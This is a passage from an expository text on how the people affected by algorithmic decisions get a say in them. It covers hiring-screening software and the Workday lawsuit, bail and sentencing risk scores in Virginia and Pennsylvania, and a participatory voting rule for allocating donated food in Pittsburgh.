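Employers can reply that a person, not the software, makes the decision, but that person can correct only the mistakes they see. A recruiter who works down a ranked list will notice a weak applicant in third place but may never reach a strong one in 150th.

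When Allegheny County's call screeners corrected their tool, they had details of the allegation that it lacked. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study had little extra information, since they never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters. Their judgment of the résumés didn't seem to help either. The researchers modelled the recruiters' preferences and compared them with the exploring model's, using applicants who had been interviewed. Among applicants whom only one of the two placed in the top half, the company had hired about 6% of those the recruiters preferred and 17% of those the model preferred.

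Li and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Hoffman and others, which found that firms made worse hires when managers made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions. This finding is a reason to be wary of overruling a model, but it concerns the quality of hires, not whether the exceptions made hiring fairer. Recruiters who always defer to a biased ranking will reproduce its bias, though they may add their own if they often overrule it. Li and colleagues cite a large study that found evidence that recruiters discriminated against Black applicants across a range of firms and industries.

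To protect applicants, a reviewer probably needs information the model lacks and time to use it. The reviewer would also need to see some of the applicants the model ranked lowest. An employer could easily arrange this by mixing a few low-ranked résumés into the pile without showing the scores.

### Suing the vendor

Applicants who had no say in a system can still go to court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

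One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley also alleges that another tool can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If so, recruiters' choices would serve directly as feedback to the tool. Workday says this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out both positions without deciding between them.

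An applicant can't tell from their own rejections, even a hundred of them, whether the software treated them unfairly. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But at the company that Li and colleagues studied, only 1.1% of applications led to an offer, and at that rate a third of people would get none. To find out whether they were treated unfairly, applicants would have to compare many applicants, which requires records that other people hold.

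The case has moved slowly. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed a claim of *disparate impact*, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The legal standard for this step was lenient, and the only immediate effect was that applicants would receive notice of the lawsuit. In summer 2026 Workday failed to get claims under California law dismissed, and the judge refused to let it immediately appeal a ruling on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of reports on the case. In September the plaintiffs asked to run the case as a class action.

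Workday replied on 10 November. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it opposes the class action and asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, so at the end of 2026 no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday's main argument against the collective is that, for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. Employers choose whether to switch the features on, and applicants may have no way of knowing. The plaintiffs could settle this with the employers' records, but the court refused to make Workday hand them over, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. The court held that the data belong to the employers and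 that Workday is not free to open their accounts. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Li and colleagues could compare recruiters with models because a company gave them its files, whereas applicants who want to challenge a ranking have to seek such records in court.

Another of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But if a tool halved someone's chance of an offer from 2% to 1%, they would be rejected or hear nothing 99 times in 100 instead of 98. That is a serious loss over a long job search, but a list of rejections would hardly show it.

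The judge has also limited what the case can establish. According to Strydom, applicants may sue Workday as the employers' agent for what its own AI does, but not for screening by criteria that an employer chose. Disparate impact claims concern protected groups, so the theatre graduate cannot bring one over her degree.

A lawsuit is a slow and expensive form of feedback, and it reaches the vendor only if the harm fits a legal category. But unlike advice, it can force the vendor to respond. Workday has had to describe its tools under questioning, and if it loses, it will have to do more than acknowledge the applicants' views.

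### Asking job seekers

Schmude and colleagues asked job seekers more directly. Twelve of the people in their interview study considered a system commissioned by the Austrian public employment agency. It predicted a job seeker's chances of finding work from characteristics such as age, education and nationality. These predictions were meant to help a counsellor decide what support to offer, not to rank applicants for an employer. The counsellor could overrule the prediction but had to give a reason. The agency never put the system into use, and suspended it in 2021 after objections about privacy.

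Six of the twelve were job seekers or had been, and six were personnel counsellors, the kind of people who would have operated the system. Each could question a researcher for half an hour and then voted on whether to adopt it:

| | Yes | No | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Counsellors | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The job seekers were more doubtful, but the groups would have been almost level if one job seeker had changed sides, so the votes are too close to establish that the two groups differ. The contrast is clearer in the other half of the study, where eleven of the twelve people who considered a fall-detecting wristband voted for it. Most of them were retired people who might wear one. People may welcome a system they expect to help them, even if it monitors them all day.

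The questions are more informative than the votes. Counsellors asked most of the questions about how the system had been developed, including whether the developers had worked with people who knew the job. One counsellor wanted to be sure she could still talk with the job seeker, since some people open up only at the third or fourth meeting. A job seeker asked whether he would see his results and whether he could appeal. He also said the system seemed to serve the agency's interests and not his own.

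Counsellors sometimes spoke up for job seekers. One noticed that the system ignored whether a person wanted to stay in their occupation or start a new one. Another learned that the "regional labour market" variable also stood in for where people lived, and called it discriminatory. An agency could have acted on either point. Operators can therefore supply some of the feedback missing from job seekers, but the job seeker is still the one who knows whether they want to change careers.

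The interviews also show how easily an institution could steer a consultation. One job seeker realised while talking to the researcher that she did not understand the system, and asked whether the researcher would have voted for it. Schmude and colleagues had taken care to keep their own opinions out of their answers, but an agency seeking approval for its system might not. The ballot was also only an exercise. The system had already been suspended, and nothing the job seekers said could change how an agency or an employer treated them.

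## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Many American courts give judges a risk score when they decide whether a defendant should wait in jail for trial or what sentence to impose. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who can apply elsewhere, a defendant cannot choose another court, and a mistake may put them in jail or prison.

### What a risk score predicts

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument gives people up to 18 points based on their age, gender, current offence and criminal record. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, a state agency that writes sentencing guidelines, built it from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 (Pennsylvania Code, *Section 305.2*). Fewer than 5 points means low risk, which covers about 18% of people, and 12 or more means high risk, which covers about 4% (*Section 305.1*). Anyone under 21 gets 5 points for age alone, according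 to Pruss (2023) in *Ghosting the Machine*, so nobody that young can count as low risk, even on a first offence.

The score estimates the chance that police will arrest the person again within three years and that the arrest will lead to a conviction. Many other scores predict rearrest alone, and bail scores often predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Judges use the scores, while police and courts supply the labels by recording whom they arrest, convict or mark absent.

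Rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending. Suppose that 100 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, and 20 in each commit a new crime. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, officers arrest ten of those who reoffended and four of those who did not. In the other, they arrest five who reoffended and one who did not. The rearrest rates are 14% and 6%, though the reoffending rate in both places is 20%. If courts then convict only the guilty, a label based on convictions gives 10% and 5%. The first neighbourhood still looks twice as dangerous because the label omits the people police didn't catch. Missed court dates are a flawed label too, since a court may record the same failure for someone who fled the state and someone who couldn't get time off work.

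People in and around a courtroom also disagree about what counts as a mistake. A judge may most fear releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. The judge may have to answer for that error in public, but the victim suffers most from it. The defendant fears being locked up for something they would never have done, and their children may suffer too. This error doesn't appear in the data, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released (the "selective labels" problem). Court staff count every missed hearing as an error because it wastes an afternoon for the lawyers and witnesses. A developer who checks scores against rearrests will count the wrongful arrest of someone scored as high risk as a correct prediction.

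### Choosing whom to release before trial

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an algorithm could choose better than judges whom to release before trial. The study used the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released roughly three-quarters of them. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main results concern missed court dates, although the paper uses the word "crime".

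The researchers could not know how the jailed defendants would have behaved, so they compared lenient judges with strict ones, relying on the fact that which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. As an invented example, suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 14 miss court, while strict judges release 80, of whom 12 miss court. The algorithm ranks the 90 people released by the lenient judges and "jails" the ten with the highest risk. If five of those ten missed court, the algorithm has released 80 people with nine failures, three fewer than the strict judges had at the same release rate. The outcomes are all known because the algorithm only "jails" people whom a judge released.

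The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. The algorithm could cut "crime" by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing "crime". Kleinberg and colleagues also report that these gains are compatible with smaller racial disparities. The simulation's results are less certain than those of the comparison between judges, because the algorithm also releases people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from similar people, as in the hiring study. They still found large gains when they allowed for the possibility that judges had noticed something missing from the files.

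The two figures are for different policies. If judges jail 26 of every 100 defendants, a 41.9% reduction releases about 11 more. Under the other policy, 26 people still go to jail, though not the same 26, so defendants as a group gain no freedom. Defendants would presumably prefer the first policy, while someone waiting to testify might prefer the second.

Even the first policy treats all jailed defendants alike. The objective counts only how many people are in jail and how many of those released miss court. It leaves out whether a defendant will lose a job or a home, who will look after their children, whether they might plead guilty just to get out, and whether a text message the day before would have brought them to court. In the simulation, jailing a single parent counts the same as jailing someone with no dependants if their risk is the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg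 and colleagues advise users of such algorithms to specify everything they value in a decision. They also found faults in human decisions, since judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative.

### What Virginia's judges did with the scores

The gains were simulated as if the algorithm made the decisions, but in practice a judge usually receives a score and may ignore it. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, fraud and theft felonies, after legislators asked for a way to keep the least risky 25% of these offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges responded.

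Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. However, Stevenson and Doleac detected no reduction in imprisonment and no gain in public safety. Scores can influence many sentences without changing the number of people imprisoned. If judges would have imprisoned 60 of 100 people, and the scores lead them to keep eight low-scoring people out of prison and imprison eight high-scoring people instead, 60 people still go to prison. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's working paper.

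Age explains part of the result. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. They continued to do so after courts began using the score. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment somewhat overall but sharply increased it among young people. An evaluator who looked only at reoffending would count the judges' leniency as bad prediction, but the judges may have understood the risk and also cared about blame.

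Judges' discretion did not always help defendants. Pruss notes that Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for pretrial leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in releases. Allegheny County's call screeners, by contrast, had narrowed their tool's racial gap. The people using a score can therefore correct its unfairness or add to it, and testing the score alone will not show which they do.

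### Nineteen hearings in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2010, hoping that judges would send fewer low-risk people to prison. The state's sentencing commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019 and scheduled 19 public hearings on them. Pruss counts more than 100 testimonies from 2017 to 2019 and reports that they were overwhelmingly negative.

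The law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to give certain groups a chance to testify. The Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) lists these groups, which include prosecutors, police chiefs, public defenders, prison wardens and judges. The list does not name any organisation of defendants, former prisoners or victims, who could testify only as "any other interested person or organization".

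Many people came to the hearings on Pennsylvania's proposed risk-assessment tool for sentencing. In Philadelphia in December 2018, Lorraine Haw of the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration asked the state to treat everyone "as a person, not a number", according to WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018). The ACLU objected that men got an extra point for being men. Formerly incarcerated people, lawyers and officials spoke at hearings in August 2019, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania's proposed risk-assessment tool is racist, critics say* (2019) reported. County probation chiefs wrote to complain about the extra work. But WHYY's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* reports that only one person, a chief public defender, testified in Harrisburg that August.

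Several witnesses wanted the legislature to repeal the mandate. Stewart Greenleaf, the former senator behind the 2010 law, urged the Commission to adopt a tool only if it would significantly reduce imprisonment and racial disparities. Philadelphia's mayor was less opposed, saying in the City of Philadelphia's *Mayor Submits Testimony to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing* (2019) that such tools could be used fairly, but that he wanted oversight and a proper evaluation. Todd Stephens, a state representative on the Commission, defended the project. He told WHYY that it was immoral to sentence people based only on their crime and record, without looking at what was driving their behaviour.

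The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), published that April, differs a good deal from the version that the Commission adopted by seven votes to two in September 2019:

| | April 2018 draft | Adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Rearrest, or return to state prison for breaking release conditions, within three years | Rearrest within three years that leads to a conviction |
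| Risk scales | Ten | One |
| Share classed as high risk | About 16% | About 4% |
| What the judge sees | A summary of the person's risk | For low- and high-risk people, a note recommending additional information |
| Gender | Counts towards the score | Counts towards the score |

The Commission had expected to adopt the April draft in June 2018 but postponed doing so after public testimony at the hearings. Senator Sharif Street, one of its members, praised the decision to delay.

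Pruss attributes the new label to the testimony, in which witnesses argued that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling. The new label should keep many baseless arrests out of the data, but it can't correct for crimes that police detect in one place and miss in another, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods.

The Commission hid the risk category from judges on the advice of the state bar association, and its director told WHYY that earlier feedback had warned about labelling defendants. The July 2019 proposal would instead have recommended a fuller report based on the county's own assessment tool. The ACLU pointed out that some of these tools count a defendant's neighbourhood or friends' criminal records, which are closely tied to race. In the adopted version, the Commission asks only for "additional information" and disavows county tools that are opaque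 or not designed for sentencing.

On accuracy, the Commission gave more attention to a group of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University whom it had asked to review the tool. They found that 48% of the people classed as high risk did not reoffend, and recommended using the tool only to identify low-risk people. The Commission refused, arguing that the tool had correctly identified 77% of those who did reoffend, but it raised the cut-off for high risk from 10 points to 12. The 77% figure comes from a table in which half of the 45,852 people were classed as high risk, while the adopted cut-off puts only about 4% in that group. About a third of all the people in the table reoffended. The smaller group could therefore include at most about 12% of those who reoffended, so the 77% figure is little guide to the accuracy of the tool that courts received.

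The Commission had a better answer on gender. It calculated that without the extra point for men, the share of women classed as high risk would rise from 7.9% to 14.0%, and the share classed as low risk would fall from 30.5% to 17.3%. Men's categories would stay the same, because the cut-offs would move down by a point. The change would therefore have hurt some women without helping men, though the figures don't settle whether the state may lawfully score men and women differently.

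### A tool that judges ignore

Courts began using the tool in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, and only two said they regularly looked at its recommendation. The tool is meant to prompt judges to order pre-sentence reports, which give background on a defendant, but neither of the two could remember it affecting such a decision. Another judge didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most. The Commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

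The hearings helped bring this about because critics got the Commission to remove the scores and categories, which left judges with a recommendation that most had no use for. Judges had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find the reports helpful. The pandemic also disrupted the training, and the resulting poor publicity made the problem worse. The Commission lists a later revalidation of the tool among its *Reports and Publications*, but a more accurate prediction would make little difference to defendants if judges still ignored the note.

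This is close to a victory for people who wanted no tool, though they failed to get the mandate repealed. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser whom Pruss quotes, called the adopted version "considerably less damaging" than earlier ones. Defendants also lost any help a working tool might have given them in avoiding prison, though Virginia's experience suggests that this loss was small. A tool that judges followed could even have harmed the people it was meant to help, because a report can take 60 days or more and a low-risk defendant might have to wait for it in jail.

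### Whether defendants should shape the tool

Defendants have a conflict of interest. Someone with four convictions has a good reason to argue that a score should ignore convictions, and if the argument succeeds, someone else may be harmed. The worry is more serious here than in a welfare office, where a missed error usually costs money.

But defendants can influence a tool's purpose, its inputs and the weight it gives to each kind of error without controlling their own scores, just as they can speak at their sentencing without deciding it. The other witnesses in Pennsylvania had interests too. Probation chiefs were worried about their workload, and many judges protect their discretion. Excluding only defendants would not remove those interests.

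How much the conflict matters depends on what defendants are asked to judge. When they criticise an input, other people can check the claim whatever its motive. The argument against using arrests was sound even if it came from someone with a long arrest record. The Commission could also test the request to drop gender and give reasons for refusing it. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) found that the testimony raised concerns about racial bias, gender discrimination and due process, which matter to anyone who might come before a court. The public, including defendants, should decide whether a tool should divert people from prison or help determine how long they stay there.

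The conflict is sharpest over how bad each kind of error is. Someone who has spent eight weeks in jail awaiting trial knows how it affected their family, but not how a burglary affected someone else's. Under the threshold formula c/(1 + c), a defendant who thinks a needless detention is four times as bad as a missed crime would detain people only if their risk is above 80%. A victim who thinks it is half as bad would detain anyone above 33%. Here too, a public body should hear from both and set the threshold itself.

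Pruss's own study is a modest example of influence without control. She paid two members of the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, one of them formerly incarcerated, to help write her interview questions. One feared that the tool would lead judges to overlook the humanity of the people they sentenced, so Pruss added questions about this. About half the judges shared the concern, which was their most common objection to risk tools in general.

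## Allocating donated food in Pittsburgh

Defendants in Pennsylvania could criticise a risk score at a hearing, but a state commission wrote it. Researchers in Pittsburgh tried a more ambitious form of participation, in which people involved in a service wrote the rule themselves. The service was 412 Food Rescue, a charity that collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, one of the charity's dispatchers chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer delivers the food.

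*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how, over a year, staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built a rule for the dispatcher's choice. Each participant created a computer model of their own judgment, and the models voted on where each donation should go.

The charity wanted an algorithm partly because a dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. It was also unhappy that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, which nobody had intended. For *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017), Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed the manager who decided where donations went at the time. She said she might be sending too much to one place because its staff answered the phone, or because "a kid smiled at me" there.

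Any rule would have to balance distance against need. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but favours wealthier neighbourhoods, where many donors are. Sending it further may reach people who need it more, if the charity can find a volunteer willing to make the trip.

### How each participant built a model

The researchers first chose which features of a match the rule could use. They kept those that people had mentioned most often in the earlier interviews and that had reliable data. The final eight were travel time, the type of food, the number of people an organisation serves, the income, poverty rate and food access of its neighbourhood, and how recently and how often it had received donations. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, in case participants used them to guess the clients' race, age or gender.

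Participants then made *pairwise comparisons*. A web page showed two made-up organisations described by these features, and the participant chose which should get the donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud.

From the answers, a computer estimated a weight for each feature, separately for each person. The value that a person places on a match is again a weighted sum (linear utility), plus some random variation because people are not perfectly consistent. The researchers assumed that this variation follows a normal distribution (the *Thurstone-Mosteller model*). If we choose the scale so that the variation in the difference between two matches has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a person prefers match x to match y is

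Φ(β·x − β·y),

where β is the person's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose someone's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pantry with a poverty score of 0.8 and a travel score of 0.6 has a value of 1.0. A nearby pantry with scores of 0.3 and 0.1 has a value of 0.5. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that this person will choose the distant pantry about 69% of the time. Training adjusts the weights until such predictions fit the person's actual answers.

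These values are meant to express what a person thinks is best for society, not what would benefit that person. The researchers also tried more complicated models, including neural networks, but the weighted sum predicted people's choices best.

In the next session, participants wrote an explicit rule. They gave points to each feature, for example more points for a higher poverty rate, and tested the rule on a few pairs. This helped some of them work out what they thought. One volunteer realised that they had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model.

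Finally, participants chose between the two models after seeing graphs of both, without being told which was which, and reviewing the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new comparisons. Ten people chose the model the computer had learned and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the new answers and the handwritten rules 78%. For one participant, however, the learned model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance, while the handwritten rules were right 80% of the time.

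The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his handwritten rule even though the learned model predicted his answers better, because he thought policy should come from principles, not a series of individual cases. One of the charity's staff preferred the learned model. Her handwritten rule favoured poorer areas, but her comparisons gave more weight to travel time, and she decided that the comparisons were closer to what mattered in practice. Both models expressed something she believed, so the way the researchers asked the question affected which opinion went into the algorithm.

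A model of a person's values can also go out of date. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call such models "algorithmic proxies" and point out that they capture those values at only one moment. A researcher they interviewed, who had worked on a similar system, found that many people's priorities had changed by the end of the process.

### Combining the rankings

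For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The *Borda rule* turns these rankings into points. If there are m organisations, the one ranked first by a model gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The organisation with the most points across all the models wins. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because it is fairly simple and still works well when the models are imperfect estimates of what people want.

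Suppose three organisations could take a load of bread: a nearby pantry, a distant pantry in a poorer area, and an after-school club. The charity's staff have 46 of the 100 votes. They rank the nearby pantry first, the club second and the distant pantry last. Everyone else ranks the distant pantry first, the nearby pantry second and the club last.

| | Points from staff | Points from everyone else | Total |
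|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 46 × 2 = 92 | 54 × 1 = 54 | 146 |
| Distant pantry | 0 | 54 × 2 = 108 | 108 |
| After-school club | 46 × 1 = 46 | 0 | 46 |

The nearby pantry wins, although most votes put the distant pantry first. If staff had only 25 votes, the nearby pantry would get 125 points and the distant one 150, so the distant pantry would win. If staff have s votes, the nearby pantry gets 100 + s points and the distant one gets 200 − 2s, so the winner changes when the staff's share of the votes passes one third.

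The club affects the result too, even though it cannot win. If it is closed that day, only the two pantries remain, and the distant one wins by 54 points to 46. Whoever decides which organisations are eligible for a donation therefore has some influence over which one gets it.

### Who got how many votes

The participants set the voting weights themselves. All but one thought that the groups should have different weights, and the researchers used the average of their answers:

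| Group | Initial participants | Completed all individual sessions | Share of votes | Votes per participant, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 5 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 5 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 2 | 11% | 1.8 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 100% | |

A couple who volunteered together count as one participant. Nearly everyone gave the staff the most weight, because the staff run the service and know all of it. As a result, one staff member's model counted about as much as the models of five recipient organisations combined. The final rule also included models for the eight people who left before participants checked their models.

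The staff had a further advantage because a dispatcher still made the final decision. The software showed the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked them. Participants mostly welcomed the dispatcher's role. One staff member said a computer would never know that people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies. But this role made the vote closer to *consultation* than to *binding participation*, because the dispatcher could overrule the other groups even though they together had 54% of the votes.

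Lee and colleagues think it is "virtually impossible" to gain by voting dishonestly, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. This seems too confident, because a pantry in a very poor area doesn't need to predict individual donations to know that a heavy weight on poverty will help it on average. But with 3 votes in 100, it could not gain much.

### The test on past donations

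Lee and colleagues tested the finished rule on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. They compared the rule's choices with those the dispatchers had made:

| | Dispatchers | Collective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to a single organisation | 59 | 20 |
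| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The *Gini index* measures inequality. It is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The collective rule spread the food much more evenly and sent somewhat more of it to poorer areas. The trips were also slightly shorter, although the charity had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives.

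An even distribution does not necessarily follow need, however. Choosing organisations at random spread food more evenly than the collective rule, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poorer areas. The difference in poverty rates is better evidence that the rule responded to need, but it is only about three percentage points and describes neighbourhoods, not the people who received the food.

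The rule probably performed better in the simulation than it would have in practice. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or could not handle a type of food, but otherwise assumed that the chosen organisation would accept the donation and that a volunteer would deliver it. Dispatchers had to deal with unanswered phones, and volunteers can refuse trips. In the 2017 interviews, one volunteer who often brought her son along was reluctant to go to certain parts of the city because she would have to leave him in the car while she helped carry food.

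The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. The dispatchers relied on memory and tended to choose organisations they had used recently, while any algorithm with access to the records can identify those that have been left out. A programmer working alone might have obtained similar results by writing a rule with a penalty for distance and bonuses for poverty and a long wait. Measuring the effect of participation would have required comparing the collective rule with one like that.

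### What the participants thought

Participants found the process fair. All said that including several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity, often because they had found the choices hard themselves. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the things she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it.

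This evidence comes from people who volunteered for the study, stayed for up to a year and got to know the researchers. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the people building it. A pantry that did not take part and began receiving fewer donations might have been harder to convince.

The staff also learned that some volunteers' models gave need as much weight as short drives, though they had assumed volunteers cared mainly about short drives. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing only from the people who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves, for example about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. An institution could learn these things from people's models without using the models as votes.

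### Whether the charity used the rule

No good evidence shows that dispatchers ever used the voting rule for real donations. Lee and colleagues built it into the charity's existing software, but in 2019 they still described deploying it as their next step. In *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, Food Rescue Hero, a nonprofit that provides software for food rescue organisations, credits the research with helping to identify the most important data for choosing recipients. The choice of features may therefore have had a lasting effect, but organisations can use the same data without the voting rule.

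The charity does use another AI tool, which has sorted written feedback from volunteers since May 2025, according to *RescueLens* (2025). The tool has analysed more than 1,200 comments and lets staff concentrate on the 0.5% of donors who cause more than 30% of the volunteers' problems. This feedback is useful, but it too comes from volunteers rather than the people who eat the food.

### The people who eat the food

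The clients of the pantries and shelters took no part in building the rule. Eight staff members of recipient organisations spoke for them, although one came from an animal shelter. Lee and colleagues say they didn't include clients because the study was about how the service operates, and clients usually don't know where their food comes from, so they lack the experience to weigh the effects on everyone involved. Lee and colleagues also say that staff know their clients and could represent them, and that the charity had no contact details for clients for privacy reasons.

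The last reason describes a real obstacle, but it can be overcome. For the 2017 study, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had interviewed five food pantry clients for about 15 minutes each, with the director's permission, while they waited their turn. Building a model took several hours over several sessions, which is a lot to ask of someone who may be short of time and have no reliable phone. But the comparisons alone took only an hour, and eight other participants had a vote without completing the rest.

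The argument about experience is weaker. Clients may know little about dispatching, but they know what it is like to live far from a shop that sells fresh food, which is one of the features the rule had to weigh. Donors also lacked relevant experience, since they have nothing more to do with the food after it leaves their doors. Participants gave them the smallest share of the votes for that reason, but clients got none.

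Staff can speak for clients only as far as the two groups agree. The 2017 interviews suggest that they may disagree about whether organisations in greater need should have a better chance of getting food, which the allocation rule had to settle. All five clients thought they should. Most of the five people from recipient organisations agreed at first, but when the interviewers asked them to rank the factors that indicate need, three refused, and in practice the group leaned towards giving every organisation an equal chance. One said they did not know whether it was more important to help someone who had been hungry for ten years or for ten weeks. The samples are tiny, and the clients all came from one pantry.

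One client suggested that people vote on which factors determine need. The researchers later built something close to this, but clients did not vote.

The exclusion also affected whose experience the rule could draw on. Four of the five clients in the 2017 interviews were African American. A volunteer, also African American, objected to sending food to the nearest organisation because Black neighbourhoods were far from the donors and would lose out again. The participants who built the rule were all white except for one Asian person.

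None of this proves that the clients did badly. The rule favoured poorer areas, as the five clients had wanted, and clients with votes might have produced much the same weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the gap and planned to include clients in later work. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participation in AI, interviewed 12 people who had written them, and found that using stand-ins for affected people is a common shortcut. One interviewee, whose project they do not name, admitted starting with the people who were easiest to contact. This left out the people the project was meant to benefit, which the interviewee called "kind of bad".

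### How much the participants disagreed

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose theorem likens training on pooled preferences to following a randomly chosen annotator, reanalysed the food data. They used 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants to estimate each person's weights. Participants mostly agreed on whether a factor should count for or against an organisation, for example that a higher poverty rate should count in its favour, and differed mainly in how strongly they felt. The same was true in a dataset on kidney allocation, but in data on trolley problems and chatbot answers, many people had opposite preferences.

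This makes the food case a fairly easy test of collective decision-making. If one person gives poverty a weight of 1 and another gives it 3, the average of 2 shifts decisions in the direction both want. If their weights are 2 and −2, the average is 0, and poverty has no effect on the decision even though both consider it important.

People can agree on which factors count for or against a pantry and still choose different pantries. Suppose a dispatcher gives distance a weight of −3 and poverty a weight of 1, while a volunteer's weights are −1 and 3. Both prefer short trips and want to help poor areas. But if one pantry is a unit further away and a unit poorer than another, its relative value is −2 for the dispatcher and +2 for the volunteer, so the dispatcher chooses the nearer pantry and the volunteer chooses the poorer one. The staff and the other groups in Pittsburgh differed in roughly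 this way.

The participants may also have agreed partly because they had all chosen to support the same charity, and none of them was deciding whether their own family would eat. In child protection or sentencing, people may disagree about whether a feature such as a past investigation should count at all, and in which direction. A vote can still produce a winner, but some people will get a rule that they consider wrong in principle, and the success in Pittsburgh is little evidence that they would accept it. Lee and colleagues suggest that groups with polarised opinions might need public discussion as well as voting.

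### When people reject all the options

In a pairwise comparison, participants choose which of two organisations should get the food. They can't answer that the charity should split the load, deliver directly to people's homes or campaign for higher benefits. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that this is a general weakness of systems that collect people's preferences, because the options may already reflect the inequality people object to.

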